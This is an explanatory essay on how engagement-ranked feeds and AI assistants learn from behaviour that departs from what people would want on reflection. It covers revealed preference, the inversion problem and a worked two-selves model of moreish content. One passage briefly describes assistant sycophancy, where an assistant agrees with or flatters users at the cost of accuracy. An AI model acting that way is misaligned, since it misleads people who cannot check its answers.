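# Designing ranking algorithms and AI assistants around human cognitive limits

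## Which human limits matter to algorithms that choose what people see

A ranking algorithm orders posts, videos, products or search results for a particular person. Social media feeds, video sites, online shops and search engines depend on these algorithms because they hold far more material than anyone could look through. AI assistants also select what a person sees, producing one reply out of a vast number of possible ones, and the person usually sees no other. Both kinds of system learn what to offer largely from how people respond.

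Companies usually use "engagement" to mean the responses they measure, such as clicks, likes, replies, viewing time, and session length. A preference inferred from what a person does is a revealed preference, while one she reports in a survey is a stated preference. Her considered preference is what she would choose on reflection, which nobody observes directly. Someone who watches cooking videos until two in the morning has revealed a preference for them, though at breakfast she may say she had wanted to be asleep by eleven. Which of these preferences a ranking algorithm should serve, and how to identify it, are questions of design as much as of psychology.

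### How a ranking algorithm works

The large platforms describe much the same procedure. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, the system first gathers the posts that a person's friends, groups and followed Pages have shared. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Other models predict how the person will respond to each post, such as whether she will scroll past it or follow a link and stay on the other website. The system then turns these predictions into a relevance score and ranks the posts. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* describes the same steps for about 100 short videos at a time. Its models' predictions include whether the viewer will stop watching within three seconds and whether she will watch more of the video than 95% of viewers watch of other videos that length.

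X, formerly Twitter, has published code as well as a description. X (2026) collects posts from the accounts a person follows and adds others from across the platform that resemble what she has engaged with before. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, reads her history of likes, replies and shares and estimates the probability of 15 different actions on each post. The score is a weighted sum:

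score(post) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a)

Here *a* stands for each possible action, P(a) is the predicted probability that this person takes action *a* on this post, and wₐ is the weight the company gives that action. The weights are positive for likes, reposts and shares, and negative for blocking, muting and reporting. TikTok also combines separate predictions into one overall score. *What Makes TikTok Tick* reproduces a leaked TikTok formula that has the same form and includes expected viewing time as one of its terms.

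X's description leaves out the current weights, but those from 2023 are partly known. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, relays one reading of the code in which a like counted as half a repost and a reply as 27 reposts. *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that companies often adjust such numbers, so the 2023 weights are only an illustration here. The probabilities in the table are invented.

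| Predicted action | Weight | Photo of a friend's garden | Post mocking a politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Reply | 27 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Score | | 0.44 | 1.14 |

The person is six times as likely to like the garden photo, but the political post still ranks higher because replies carry so much weight and people reply to what annoys them. If there were also a 2% chance that she would mark the political post "not interested", and no such chance for the photo, a weight of −35 on that action would lower the political post's score by 0.70 and put it just below the photo. The order depends on the company's choice of weights as well as on the accuracy of the predictions.

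Whatever a user does after seeing a post becomes data. If she writes an angry reply to a political post, her history records another reply to that kind of post, and the model will tend to predict more of them. Engineers also learn from behaviour through A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a product to two random groups and compare what the groups do. Outsiders can inspect only part of this process. *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, from the Hamburg media research institute Leibniz-HBI, notes that information about the training data and the final model was missing. X's May 2026 release adds a small pre-trained model that lets anyone run the pipeline, but not reproduce the live feed.

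### Four limits

Attention is the oldest of these concerns. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), Herbert Simon treated it as a problem of resource allocation. Information uses up the attention of those who receive it, so attention becomes scarce when information is abundant. In passages reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), Simon added that recipients bear most of the cost of information, since the cost of a newspaper includes the time spent reading it. He concluded that a new information system reduces the demands on an organisation's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out.

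Feeds are ranked because of this limit. Meta says that most people have more in their Feed than they could browse in one session, and a purely chronological list would leave all the sifting to the reader. The limit also makes the order matter, since few people will reach a post in two-hundredth place. Simon's test applies even more directly to assistants. An assistant passes it by reducing forty emails to five lines, but fails it by answering a yes-or-no question with nine paragraphs. More recommendations can also mean less attention to each. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020), a paper led from the software company Adobe, lists "recommendation fatigue" as a practical problem, in which people who get too many advertisements and promotional emails soon stop looking at them.

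Weak self-control is the failure to do what one has already decided to do. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes Netflix users who fill their watch lists with highbrow films they intend to watch, then stream the lowbrow shows that the algorithm recommends. Feeds make this problem constant because the next item is always there, and users have to make an effort to stop but not to continue. The problem arises less often with assistants, but it matters when it does. For example, a student who means to work through a problem herself can get the finished solution by typing one line.

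Automatic behaviour consists of fast responses made with little conscious thought. Unlike with weak self-control, the person may never notice that there was a choice. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, stress that in predictable surroundings, practised people's automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones, sometimes substantially so. A driver who had to reason about every red light would be a danger to others. But fast responses can also reflect habits and stereotypes that people would disown. Someone may automatically stop scrolling at a photograph of a car crash, and the feed records this as interest. A model trained to predict whether someone leaves a video within three seconds learns from behaviour that leaves little time for deliberation.

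Assistants inherit people's automatic behaviour from the human judgements that developers train them on. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a parallel in medicine, where programs that read X-rays usually learn from radiologists' past readings. Studies suggest that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start, so the program learns from tired judgements as well as fresh ones. As far as Kleinberg and Mullainathan know, developers of such programs typically do not record how long the radiologist had been working. Training a chatbot on hurried thumbs-up ratings raises the same problem, and the people giving those ratings have less expertise.

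People also have a limited capacity to check what they are told. Simon remarked that some people talk faster than the rest of us can refute, and that we find the hole in the argument only the next day. A reader who scrolls past thirty claims about a distant war in ten minutes cannot check them all either, though she can look for other posts that contradict them. Someone who asks an assistant about a drug interaction gets one fluent answer about a subject she does not know. More time would not always help her, because she may lack the knowledge to judge the answer. This limit leads to two problems with assistants. Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong and checking would have been worthwhile. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate, and people who cannot judge the accuracy may well reward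 the flattery.

### The argument, and where it is open to dispute

Kleinberg and Mullainathan use an imaginary "smart" pantry to show how these limits can defeat a well-meant product. The pantry tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. Its maker carries no advertising and earns money only if owners are pleased enough in the long run to buy another or recommend it to friends. The pantry never runs out of milk and sometimes finds a new food that the owner likes. But he cannot resist Doritos, and had limited how many he ate by buying only small bags. Because the small bags empty fast, the pantry orders large ones, then more of them, and he ends up eating far more than he wants to.

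The general argument has four premises, the last of which draws the practical consequence:

1. Algorithms learn their goals from behaviour.
2. Behaviour departs systematically from considered preference.
3. Optimising for behaviour enlarges the departure.
4. A designer therefore needs a model of the human as well as of the content.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that this problem can arise even when a platform does not put profit before its users. They assume a platform that wants only to make its users better off but sees only what they do. They do not deny the familiar complaint that profit distorts design. If they are right, replacing advertisements with subscriptions would remove one cause of bad feeds but leave another.

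Morewedge and colleagues say that even non-profit organisations and governments build algorithms that fall short, but the evidence for this is less exact than it looks. *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short* (Morewedge, 2024) describes a health care system whose algorithm used past spending as a proxy for medical need and so favoured white patients over Black ones. The proxy was bad, but the problem had nothing to do with anyone's impulses. The paper's example from Meta is closer to the point. When the company sent users only the most relevant notifications, visits to Facebook fell at first, then recovered and grew over the long term, so short-run behaviour was a poor guide even to the company's own interest.

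Platforms' algorithms seem to learn mostly, though not only, from behaviour. YouTube gives long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its two goals, and it collects stated preferences through a "not interested" button and surveys that ask people to rate videos they have watched. But its help page says that its homepage relies primarily on watch history, and X says that its model works out relevance from engagement history with no hand-made rules. TikTok goes further and describes a higher score, which it builds from predicted interactions, as "a closer match to your preferences". *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), an audit of TikTok's feed, found that explicit objections have some effect. But the most effective of them, the "Not interested" option, is hard to find, and once the accounts in the audit stopped objecting to a topic, the topic came back to dominate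 many of their feeds.

Few people dispute that behaviour sometimes diverges from considered preference. This is a problem for ranking algorithms when the divergence is systematic. Random slips would cancel out over billions of clicks, but a consistent lean towards the tempting or the familiar does not, and more data only measures the lean more precisely. People still disagree about whether considered preferences should take priority. Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that a person's actual preferences are those of the patient, forward-looking self. Morewedge and colleagues mention readers who value news about the economy but feel that they can manage only sport and entertainment after work, and it is not obvious that those readers are making a mistake.

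The claim about optimisation needs the most qualification. Suppose that a post's engagement is the sum of its value to the reader and its pull, meaning everything else that draws her to it. Suppose also that the two are independent and normally distributed, and that pull has twice the standard deviation of value. A post five units above average in engagement will, on average, be only one unit above average in value and four in pull. The gap between engagement and value widens as an algorithm selects more strongly for engagement. The reader still gains, because the chosen posts are somewhat better than average. But if the correlation between pull and value falls below −0.5, with the same standard deviations, the most engaging posts are worse for her than an average one.

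Kleinberg and colleagues reach a similarly conditional conclusion from a richer model, in which an impulsive self and a deliberate self share control of a browsing session. In this model, more engagement makes users happier for some kinds of content and less happy for others. They compare the platform to a party host. Constantly refilling the salad bowl does no harm, but doing the same with potato chips may be unwelcome. Optimisation can therefore enlarge the departure, but whether it leaves people worse off depends on what the platform has to offer and which way it moves.

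A company might not need a model of the human if it surveyed people more often or gave them better controls. Morewedge and colleagues think surveys should supplement behavioural data but could not replace it, because people often cannot explain their own preferences. Theocharous and colleagues, who are engineers in industry, also argue that the next generation of recommenders must take account of human cognitive biases. However, they measure long-term success by total clicks per user over many visits, which is still a measure of behaviour. A model of when people are inattentive or easily tempted could help a designer protect them, but it could equally help sell them things, and accepting the argument for such a model does not ensure that a company will use it to protect people.

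## What behaviour shows about what a person wants

The idea that choices reveal preferences comes from economics. Economists could not observe how much satisfaction a shopper got from bread or wine, but they could see what he bought. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of demand on purchases alone. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when he could have afforded another, he reveals that he prefers the basket he bought. Samuelson added a test of consistency called the weak axiom of revealed preference. It says that the shopper should never buy the rejected basket when he could also have afforded the one he chose before.

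Someone who takes crisps over an apple every evening passes this test, whether he enjoys the crisps or regrets them every time. Economists needed stronger assumptions to infer welfare from purchases. *Debiasing or regularisation?*, a paper on behavioural economics, lists them: a person can rank any two outcomes, her rankings are consistent, they do not depend on irrelevant features of the situation, and her choices reveal them. Research has since found that people's actual choices systematically violate the assumptions about consistency and context.

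Clicks are harder to interpret than purchases. An economist who knows the prices and the shopper's income knows what the shopper could have bought. A platform's operator knows what was on the screen, but not what the person noticed. A click reveals a considered preference only if the person noticed the alternatives, chose deliberately, and is willing to stand by the choice afterwards. Someone who taps the top search result without looking at the fifth has not compared the two. A company can ignore these conditions if it only wants to forecast clicks, but not if it wants to please its users.

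### Where behaviour and wants come apart

People with weak self-control make choices they would not stand by. Morewedge and colleagues point out that algorithms observe preferences at the moment of decision, not in foresight or hindsight. A smoker looks like a loyal customer to a shop that sees only purchases, although most smokers want to quit. In an experiment they cite, researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users reported greater well-being and afterwards used Facebook 22% less than before. Morewedge and colleagues infer that part of the earlier use was habit. That seems reasonable, but more than three quarters of the use continued after the break, and the experiment cannot show how much of that the users would endorse.

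Automatic behaviour does not meet the condition that choices be deliberate. For example, Morewedge and colleagues note that people may save more for retirement if the deductions come out of future pay rises than if they reduce present income. An algorithm trained on the first arrangement would infer that workers prefer to save, and one trained on the second that they prefer to spend, even if the workers were identical. People can also be unaware of patterns in their own choices. When Amazon trained a hiring algorithm on its past decisions, the algorithm revealed a gender bias that people had not noticed when looking at those decisions one by one. Automatic behaviour may also explain why an audit found that Facebook's feed ranked friends from other ethnic or religious groups lower than users' stated preferences would warrant.

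People also try too few new things, so their history understates how much they would enjoy variety. Kleinberg and Mullainathan think this helps to explain why the internet can feel small, and quote a blogger who spends nearly all his time online on the same handful of sites. One engineering remedy, "calibrated recommendations", gives a listener the same mix of music as her history. If 90% of the music she has played is rock, about 90% of her recommendations will be rock. This stops the algorithm from narrowing her listening further, but it treats her lack of exploration as a preference. If she would settle on 60% rock after a fair trial of everything, the algorithm would have to get her there by recommending music that her behaviour suggests she doesn't want.

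Recommenders need many observations to predict well, so a shortage of data also leads them to favour what is already popular. Morewedge and colleagues remark that without considerable engineering, recommenders would suggest Harry Potter to people reading a French cookbook.

### The inversion problem

Kleinberg and Mullainathan call the task of inferring an unmeasured mental state from behaviour an inversion problem, and compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments record only how long a sound takes to come back. Converting that time into a distance requires a physical model, because the speed of sound in water depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. If the commander assumes a speed of 1,500 metres per second, an echo that returns after two seconds seems to come from an object 1,500 metres away. If the speed is really 1,450, the object is 50 metres closer. More pings would reduce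 random error in the timing, but not this 50-metre error.

Clicks need interpreting, as sonar data do, but the need is less obvious. The smart pantry in the previous section is designed as if its owner's behaviour needed no interpreting. Its maker promises that it will learn his preferences, but it learns what he will eat. With another year of data it might predict his crisp consumption precisely, and it would still order the large bags, because a record of eating doesn't show that the small bags were a compromise between wanting crisps and wanting his clothes to fit.

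The usual way of testing an algorithm also fails to reveal the mistake. Developers check its predictions against behaviour that was not in its training data, and the pantry would pass this test easily. To discover the mistake, they would need evidence about what the owner wanted, which the test does not include.

Inferring what people want from their behaviour, the inversion problem, is different from balancing several objectives. The designers of a navigation program may disagree about how to weigh a short route against low fuel consumption, but they can measure both. The designers of a feed that adds up predicted likes, replies and shares are in the same position as long as they treat these actions as the goals. But if they want to know how far a reply shows that the reader valued the post, they face the inversion problem, and adjusting the weights will not solve it without further evidence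 about why people reply.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest that inversion problems may be much more common than problems of pure prediction. They base this on having struggled to think of cases in which behaviour plainly shows a mental state, while finding counterexamples easily. This shows that behaviour and mental state can differ almost anywhere, but not how much they usually differ. In the pantry example, the owner's behaviour seems to have accurately shown what they wanted when it came to milk.

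### Algorithms that copy experts

Developers face the same problem when they train a program on the decisions of professionals. They want the expert's considered judgement, but they only have the decision she made at the time. Fatigue can make the two differ, as radiologists' higher error rates at the end of their shifts suggest. Kleinberg and Mullainathan add that a radiologist may overlook how rare a condition is, or feel after several clear X-rays that a positive one is due. In one experiment, researchers superimposed a gorilla on the last X-ray in a set, and a large share of radiologists did not see it. A program trained to predict radiologists' readings will learn these errors along with their skill.

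Baseball umpires make an error that is easy to see. The rule book defines the strike zone, the area a pitch must pass through to be called a strike, as a rectangle, but umpires enforce a shorter, wider, irregular oval. A robot umpire trained on their calls would learn the oval, however many umpires it copied.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a 2021 study of knee pain by Pierson and colleagues. Algorithms meant to detect knee pain usually learn to predict a clinician's judgement of the knee instead. The study showed that clinicians are more likely to miss physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients, so an algorithm that copies the clinicians will miss them too. Kleinberg and Mullainathan attribute the clinicians' errors to implicit bias. A diagnostic standard that works less well for some patients could produce the same errors, but copying the clinicians' judgements would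 be a mistake in either case.

These examples differ in how easily a developer could correct the error. The rule book defines a strike, and patients can say whether their knees hurt. X-ray readings can rarely be checked against an independent standard, and even a biopsy result is often a pathologist's judgement. There is no set standard for what a person would prefer after reflection, so a feed is harder to correct than a robot umpire.

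### Ten crisps and many explanations

Suppose a man eats ten crisps from a large bowl while watching a film. An observer counts the crisps correctly and tries to work out how many the man wanted. The table gives five explanations, each pairing a goal with a way of acting on it.

| What he wants | How he acts | Crisps eaten | What would suit him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | Does what he wants | 10 | The same again |
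| Three | Eats seven more on impulse | 10 | A smaller bowl |
| Twenty | Holds back in front of guests | 10 | A bowl to himself |
| Nothing in particular | Eats ten out of habit | 10 | Anything |
| Any number but ten | Does what he wants least | 10 | Any other number |

The last explanation is absurd, but the count does not rule it out. If the number eaten is the number wanted plus an error, the observer has one equation with two unknowns. Watching for a thousand evenings would establish that the number eaten is ten, but the number wanted and the error would remain as uncertain as before.

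Changing the situation might help show what the man wants. Suppose he eats only four crisps when the bowl is across the room. If distance weakens the impulse and changes nothing else, he probably wants four or fewer. But he might want ten and think the last six aren't worth getting up for. The observer has to assume something about how distance affects people before this evidence favours either explanation.

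Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this point. They describe a person by a goal R, which assigns a reward to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the goal into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and all his biases. The observer sees the resulting behaviour π and looks for pairs that satisfy

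p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would reveal nothing new. Even then, for any behaviour and any goal, some planner (a way of turning goals into actions) would produce that behaviour from that goal. The proof needs only a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the goal, as when the man eats ten crisps out of habit.

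Scientists often choose the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. One of the simplest explanations is that the person does whatever he wants and wants exactly what he does, which is revealed preference in its most literal form. The explanation that he has no goal and acts from habit is equally simple, or nearly so. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's goal from its opposite.

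A believable explanation is longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann call this claim a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. They also have to assume a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. The problem of opposite goals does not depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that behaviour and simplicity together cannot determine what a person wants.

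They conclude that observation alone is not enough, and that an observer also needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions constantly, as when they see a friend finish a family-sized bag of crisps and groan, and conclude that he ate more than he wanted. However, judgements about what is rational vary between and within cultures, and even the order of questions in a survey can change how someone assesses her own values. A designer who builds in one set of assumptions will therefore misread some users.

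Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how much a wrong assumption about how people choose affects attempts to infer their goals. They used simulated people because a real person's true goal isn't known, so guesses about it can't be scored. They started from the standard planning equation, in which an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. They then altered one part of the equation at a time to make the simulated people short-sighted, over-optimistic, loss-averse and so on, and had a program infer each person's goal from the resulting behaviour. Researchers in this field usually assume that people choose well apart from random slips. When the simulated person had a systematic bias instead, inference based on that assumption could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess.

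In many cases, the program did much better with a model of the right type of bias than with the usual assumption, even if the model had the wrong strength. It also did better when the model had the wrong form of short-sightedness.

Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can reveal more about what someone wants than perfectly rational behaviour, provided that the observer models the bias correctly. In one simulated world, a rational agent always took the long way round to a large reward, so its route didn't show whether a smaller reward nearby was worth anything. A short-sighted agent took the nearby reward only if it was worth something, so its choice did show this. In a driving simulation with four possible goals, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, and the program inferring their goal learned almost nothing. When they planned only three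 steps ahead, the program's initial uncertainty fell by about half. These are small artificial worlds with no human subjects, and the benefit depends on knowing the bias in advance. The results do suggest that a system could learn something about what a person wants from their weakness for crisps, if it recognised it as a weakness.

### The case for revealed preference

Behaviour is still useful evidence of what a person wants. A platform gets it from every user at every visit, while a survey costs more and reaches fewer people. Behaviour is also harder to fake than a survey answer. A person can easily say that she would like more lectures on Roman history, but she will probably not spend an hour watching one just to look serious. A like is easier to fake, because it takes a fraction of a second and a bot can supply it.

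Behaviour can also reveal tastes that people did not know they had. The smart pantry's owner could not have asked for the new foods it found for him, because he had never heard of them. Morewedge and colleagues object to relying on revealed preferences, but accept that doing so can identify preferences a person is unaware of.

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued that preference and choice are different and that theorists should keep them apart. Defenders of modern revealed preference theory reply that it never ruled out motives and other mental processes. Hédoin (2016) finds that this only partly answers Sen. The reply is also little help to a platform that wants to know whether its users are better off, because someone can act on her motives and still regret what she did.

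Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, go much further and claim that even strong addictions are usually rational. They include addictions to work, music and television as well as to drugs. In their model, a person's satisfaction depends on how much of a good he consumes now, c, and on a stock S left by past consumption. In its simplest form, the stock changes according to

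dS/dt = c − δS

where δ is the rate at which the effects of past consumption wear off. The person chooses a plan that maximises his satisfaction over his whole life. If the good is harmful, he counts its full price, which is what he pays for it plus the future harm to his satisfaction and earnings. He is potentially addicted if consuming more now leads him to consume more later. This happens when past consumption raises the appeal of the good by more than it raises the full price.

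A viewer who watches a series every night may fit this description, in that each episode makes the next more rewarding and he has already taken the lost sleep into account. The model also predicts that addicts will often binge, and that those with strong addictions will quit abruptly if they quit at all. A platform therefore cannot conclude from a night of continuous viewing that the viewer has lost control.

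The argument is less surprising given what Becker and Murphy mean by "rational". They allow a person to discount the future to any degree, or even ignore it. Much of what other people would call weakness is rational in this sense. But the person in their model has stable preferences and keeps to his plan, so he has no reason to put temptation out of his own reach. The pantry's owner did this when he bought only small bags. That choice is better evidence of inner conflict than the amount he ate, though he might have bought small bags just to keep his crisps fresh.

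Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, found that monthly cigarette consumption fell after American states had passed tax increases but before these took effect. Smokers therefore seem to look ahead, as Becker and Murphy's model predicts. But Gruber and Koszegi then changed one thing in that model, giving the smoker preferences that are inconsistent over time, as when someone plans to quit next month and postpones it when the month arrives. The changed model also predicts that smokers will look ahead.

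The two models imply different taxes. If smokers are rational in Becker and Murphy's sense, the government should tax them only for the harm they do to others. If their preferences are inconsistent, it should also consider the harm they do to themselves, and Gruber and Koszegi estimate that the best tax is then at least a dollar a pack higher. The finding that smokers look ahead fits both models, so it does not show which tax is right.

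### Inferring part of the answer

Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that an algorithm can benefit from inferring even part of what people want. Search engines improved when their designers allowed for position bias, people's tendency to click what is high on the list, without fully working out what searchers were thinking. Similarly, the pantry could go on ordering vegetables by simple prediction and treat crisps as a case with several possible motives. They compare this partial knowledge to the uncertainty interval around a statistical estimate, which can be enough to act on. If the owner probably wants somewhere between three crisps and twenty, small bags are a sensible compromise, because an owner who wants twenty can just open another bag.

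A designer can compare several kinds of behaviour to find out where caution is needed. Clicking is more automatic than reading an article to the end, so designers have reason to doubt that people want a post that many click on but few finish. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also suggest commenting as a more deliberate act, but it can be impulsive too, as with the angry replies that push political posts up a feed. Surveys of a small sample can also show which groups of people regret which choices.

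Giving more weight to more deliberate behaviour should reduce the bias but probably will not remove it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people favour posts from their own group by 30 points when they click and by 20 points when they read to the end. If a fully deliberate choice were as far beyond reading to the end as reading to the end is beyond clicking, linear extrapolation would give a remaining preference of 10 points. The true figure would be higher if the effect of deliberation tapers off and lower if it grows. The platform has no data beyond the most deliberate behaviour it records, so the designer needs a model of how deliberation works to estimate what people would choose with more of it.

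Psychological models of behaviour are seldom exact enough for a ranking algorithm to infer what a person wants. Psychologists can say that people rely more on stereotypes when they act automatically, but the algorithm requires an estimate of how much more. Economists can make such estimates for impatience. Many people would take $5 today over $10 tomorrow, yet would wait the extra day for the $10 if both dates were a week away, and economists have turned this pattern into formulas whose parameters they can estimate. In 2023 Kleinberg and Mullainathan knew of no formal technique that combined psychological models with machine learning to do the same for inversion problems, which involve inferring mental states, such as preferences, from behaviour.

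## A model of impulse and deliberation on a content platform

Inferring what people want is hard in general, so Kleinberg and colleagues study one decision, whether to continue to the next item in a feed or leave. Their model gives each person two selves that may disagree about this decision. In the model, even if a platform aims only to please its users, engagement can rise at every step while the users get less and less out of their visits, until they quit.

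The party host has the same difficulty, since a guest who empties the crisp bowl may be hoping that somebody will move it out of reach. Serving no crisps would be an overreaction. The host needs to know which foods each guest tends to overeat, since some overeat nuts and others do not.

### Two selves and one session

A person goes through a stream of posts or videos one at a time. Her deliberate self looks ahead and considers whether staying is worth the time. Her impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of her. In this model, "better off" means better off in the deliberate self's judgement. Four quantities determine what happens:

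- The value v is what an average item is worth to the deliberate self while she still wants more.
- The outside value W is what she would get by spending the same time on something else, such as sleep.
- The span q is the chance after each item that the deliberate self still gains from continuing.
- The moreishness p is the chance that an item makes the impulsive self go on to the next one.

The impulsive self is faster. If an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item before she has considered leaving. The deliberate self decides whether to open the app, but after that it decides whether to stay only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self.

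If q is 0.8, there is a 20% chance after each item that she has had enough, in which case any later items are worth nothing to her. One sentence in the paper misprints this chance as q. It should be 1 − q, as in the paper's formulas and on Kleinberg and colleagues' conference poster.

The user continues as long as she still gains from it, whichever self is in charge. The deliberate self has no reason to leave early, because the chance of having had enough is the same after every item, so a visit that was worth starting is still worth continuing. Once she has had enough, she would like to leave, but she can do so only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The overrun is the items she looks at between having had enough and leaving.

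Let A be the expected number of items she wants. She always wants at least one, and with probability q she is then back where she started, so A = 1 + qA, which gives A = 1/(1 − q). Let B be the expected overrun. With probability p, the last item she wanted draws her into one more, which can draw her into another with the same probability, so B = p(1 + B), which gives B = p/(1 − p).

Each item she wants gives her v on average and costs her W, because she could have been doing something else. Each overrun item also costs W but gives her nothing. Her expected net benefit from a visit, or utility, is therefore

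U = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The expected session length, which is the model's measure of engagement, is

L = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If U would be negative, the deliberate self doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Rearranging the first formula gives U = v/(1 − q) − W × L. The person receives v/(1 − q) in total from the items she wants, and gives up W for every item she looks at. The platform observes L but not what she received, so it cannot tell whether she got more out of a longer session or only gave up more.

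### Equal engagement, unequal benefit

Suppose that W is 1 and v is 3. The table shows what happens as the moreishness or the span changes.

| Feed | p | q | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| Some moreishness | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 9 |
| Longer span | 0 | 5/6 | 6 | 12 |
| More moreishness | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Quitting point | 10/11 | 0.8 | 15 | 0 |

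Raising p to 0.5 and raising q to 5/6 both lengthen the average session from five items to six, so A/B tests of the two changes would give the same result. A company that believed longer sessions mean happier users would adopt both with equal confidence, although one lowers the user's utility by 1 unit per visit and the other raises it by 2. The belief would be correct if people had no impulsive self and the value of an item stayed the same.

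Sessions keep getting longer until p reaches 10/11, where ten of the fifteen items are overrun and the visit has no net value to her. If moreishness rises any further, she stops visiting and her session length drops from fifteen items to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero utility. They compare the drop to a user publicly announcing that she will delete her account, and say that such users are often the most engaged, but give no figures.

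Even a browser extension built to reorder the feed in the user's interest would make the same mistake if its only data were how long she spent on each item.

Counting users can reveal problems that a platform would miss by measuring only session length, because people with better things to do will quit sooner. In the example, a person visits as long as W × L is below 15. Suppose that people's outside values, W, are spread evenly between 0 and 3. When p is zero, everyone visits and looks at five items on average. When p rises to 5/6, sessions last ten items, but only people with an outside value below 1.5 still come. The average session has doubled, but half the users have left, so total viewing is unchanged. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the number of users, or total viewing across all users, as well as the sessions of those who remain.

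### The content manifold

A platform can't set p, q or v directly. Its engineers can favour shorter videos, newer ones or ones from friends, and each choice affects all three numbers in ways they don't observe. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "content manifold" for the set of combinations of p, q and v that the available content can produce. It can be pictured as a curve or surface with p, q and v as its axes. When engineers optimise for engagement, they move across this surface knowing only whether sessions get longer or shorter.

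Crisps and salads lie on different manifolds. Even a tempting salad is usually nourishing, so a host who always served the salad that guests ate most of would do little harm. With crisps, the same policy would favour the ones that guests overeat. A restaurant can find out how nourishing its food is, and new dishes appear slowly, whereas a platform seldom observes what a video is worth to the viewer and chooses from an immense stock that grows every day. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that the party host would be comparable to a platform only if the host bioengineered the crisps to maximise how many of them people eat.

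A platform can also get new combinations of p, q and v by drawing each item at random from several sources. The feed's p, q and v are then weighted averages of the sources' values, but its utility is not. Suppose science clips have a moreishness of 0 and gossip clips 0.9, and both have a v of 3 and a q of 0.8. A feed of only science is worth 10 to the user, and a feed of only gossip is worth 1. An equal mix has a moreishness of 0.45 and is worth about 9.2, because a science clip soon interrupts any run of gossip and lets her leave. In this model, some moreish content does little harm if the feed has enough other content, and a suggested break works as another source in the mix.

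### When moreishness comes with value

People often value the content that grips them, as with a good thriller. Suppose v = 3 + p, with W still at 1 and q at 0.8.

| Moreishness p | Value v | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.55 | 3.55 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.8 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.936 | 3.936 | 19.7 | 0 |

Engagement is a good guide to the user's welfare until p reaches about 0.55. From there to 0.8, each increase in p makes her worse off, though she still does better than with no moreishness. Beyond 0.8 she is worse off than with the original feed, and engagement peaks where her utility is zero.

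Some moreishness helps her here because every item she wants is more valuable, while her overrun is only slightly longer. More generally, if v rises by a for each unit of p, the best feed has some moreishness only when a is greater than W(1 − q), which is 0.2 in this example. Kleinberg and colleagues omit this condition when they state the result, though it appears in their proof.

With the best feed in the table, the user overruns by an average of 1.2 items, which she may well regret. A company that tried to eliminate regretted viewing would therefore give her a worse feed. It could also reach its target by driving her away, because she would then have no viewing to regret.

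### Why engagement and utility part

Kleinberg and colleagues generalise from these examples by comparing the most engaging content on a manifold with the content that is best for the user. They prove that if the two differ, the most engaging content is more moreish, or it has a longer span and a lower value per item, or both.

To see why, suppose the most engaging content is no more moreish than the best content. Its longer sessions must then come from a longer span. If its items were also worth at least as much to the user, she would get at least as much from each of more items, so this content would be better for her than the best content, which is impossible. Its items must therefore be worth less.

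Content with a longer span but a lower value can mislead a company even when users have perfect self-control. Someone who wants to fix a dripping tap could watch a few clear videos or a long, padded series that explains a little at a time. Suppose that p is zero in both cases and W is 1. The clear videos have a value of 3 and a span of 0.8, so a session lasts five items and is worth 10, net of W. The padded series has a value of 1.5 and a span of 0.9, so a session lasts ten items and is worth 5. The padded series doubles engagement but halves the benefit to the viewer. A tool for resisting temptation would not help her, because she chose to continue each time.

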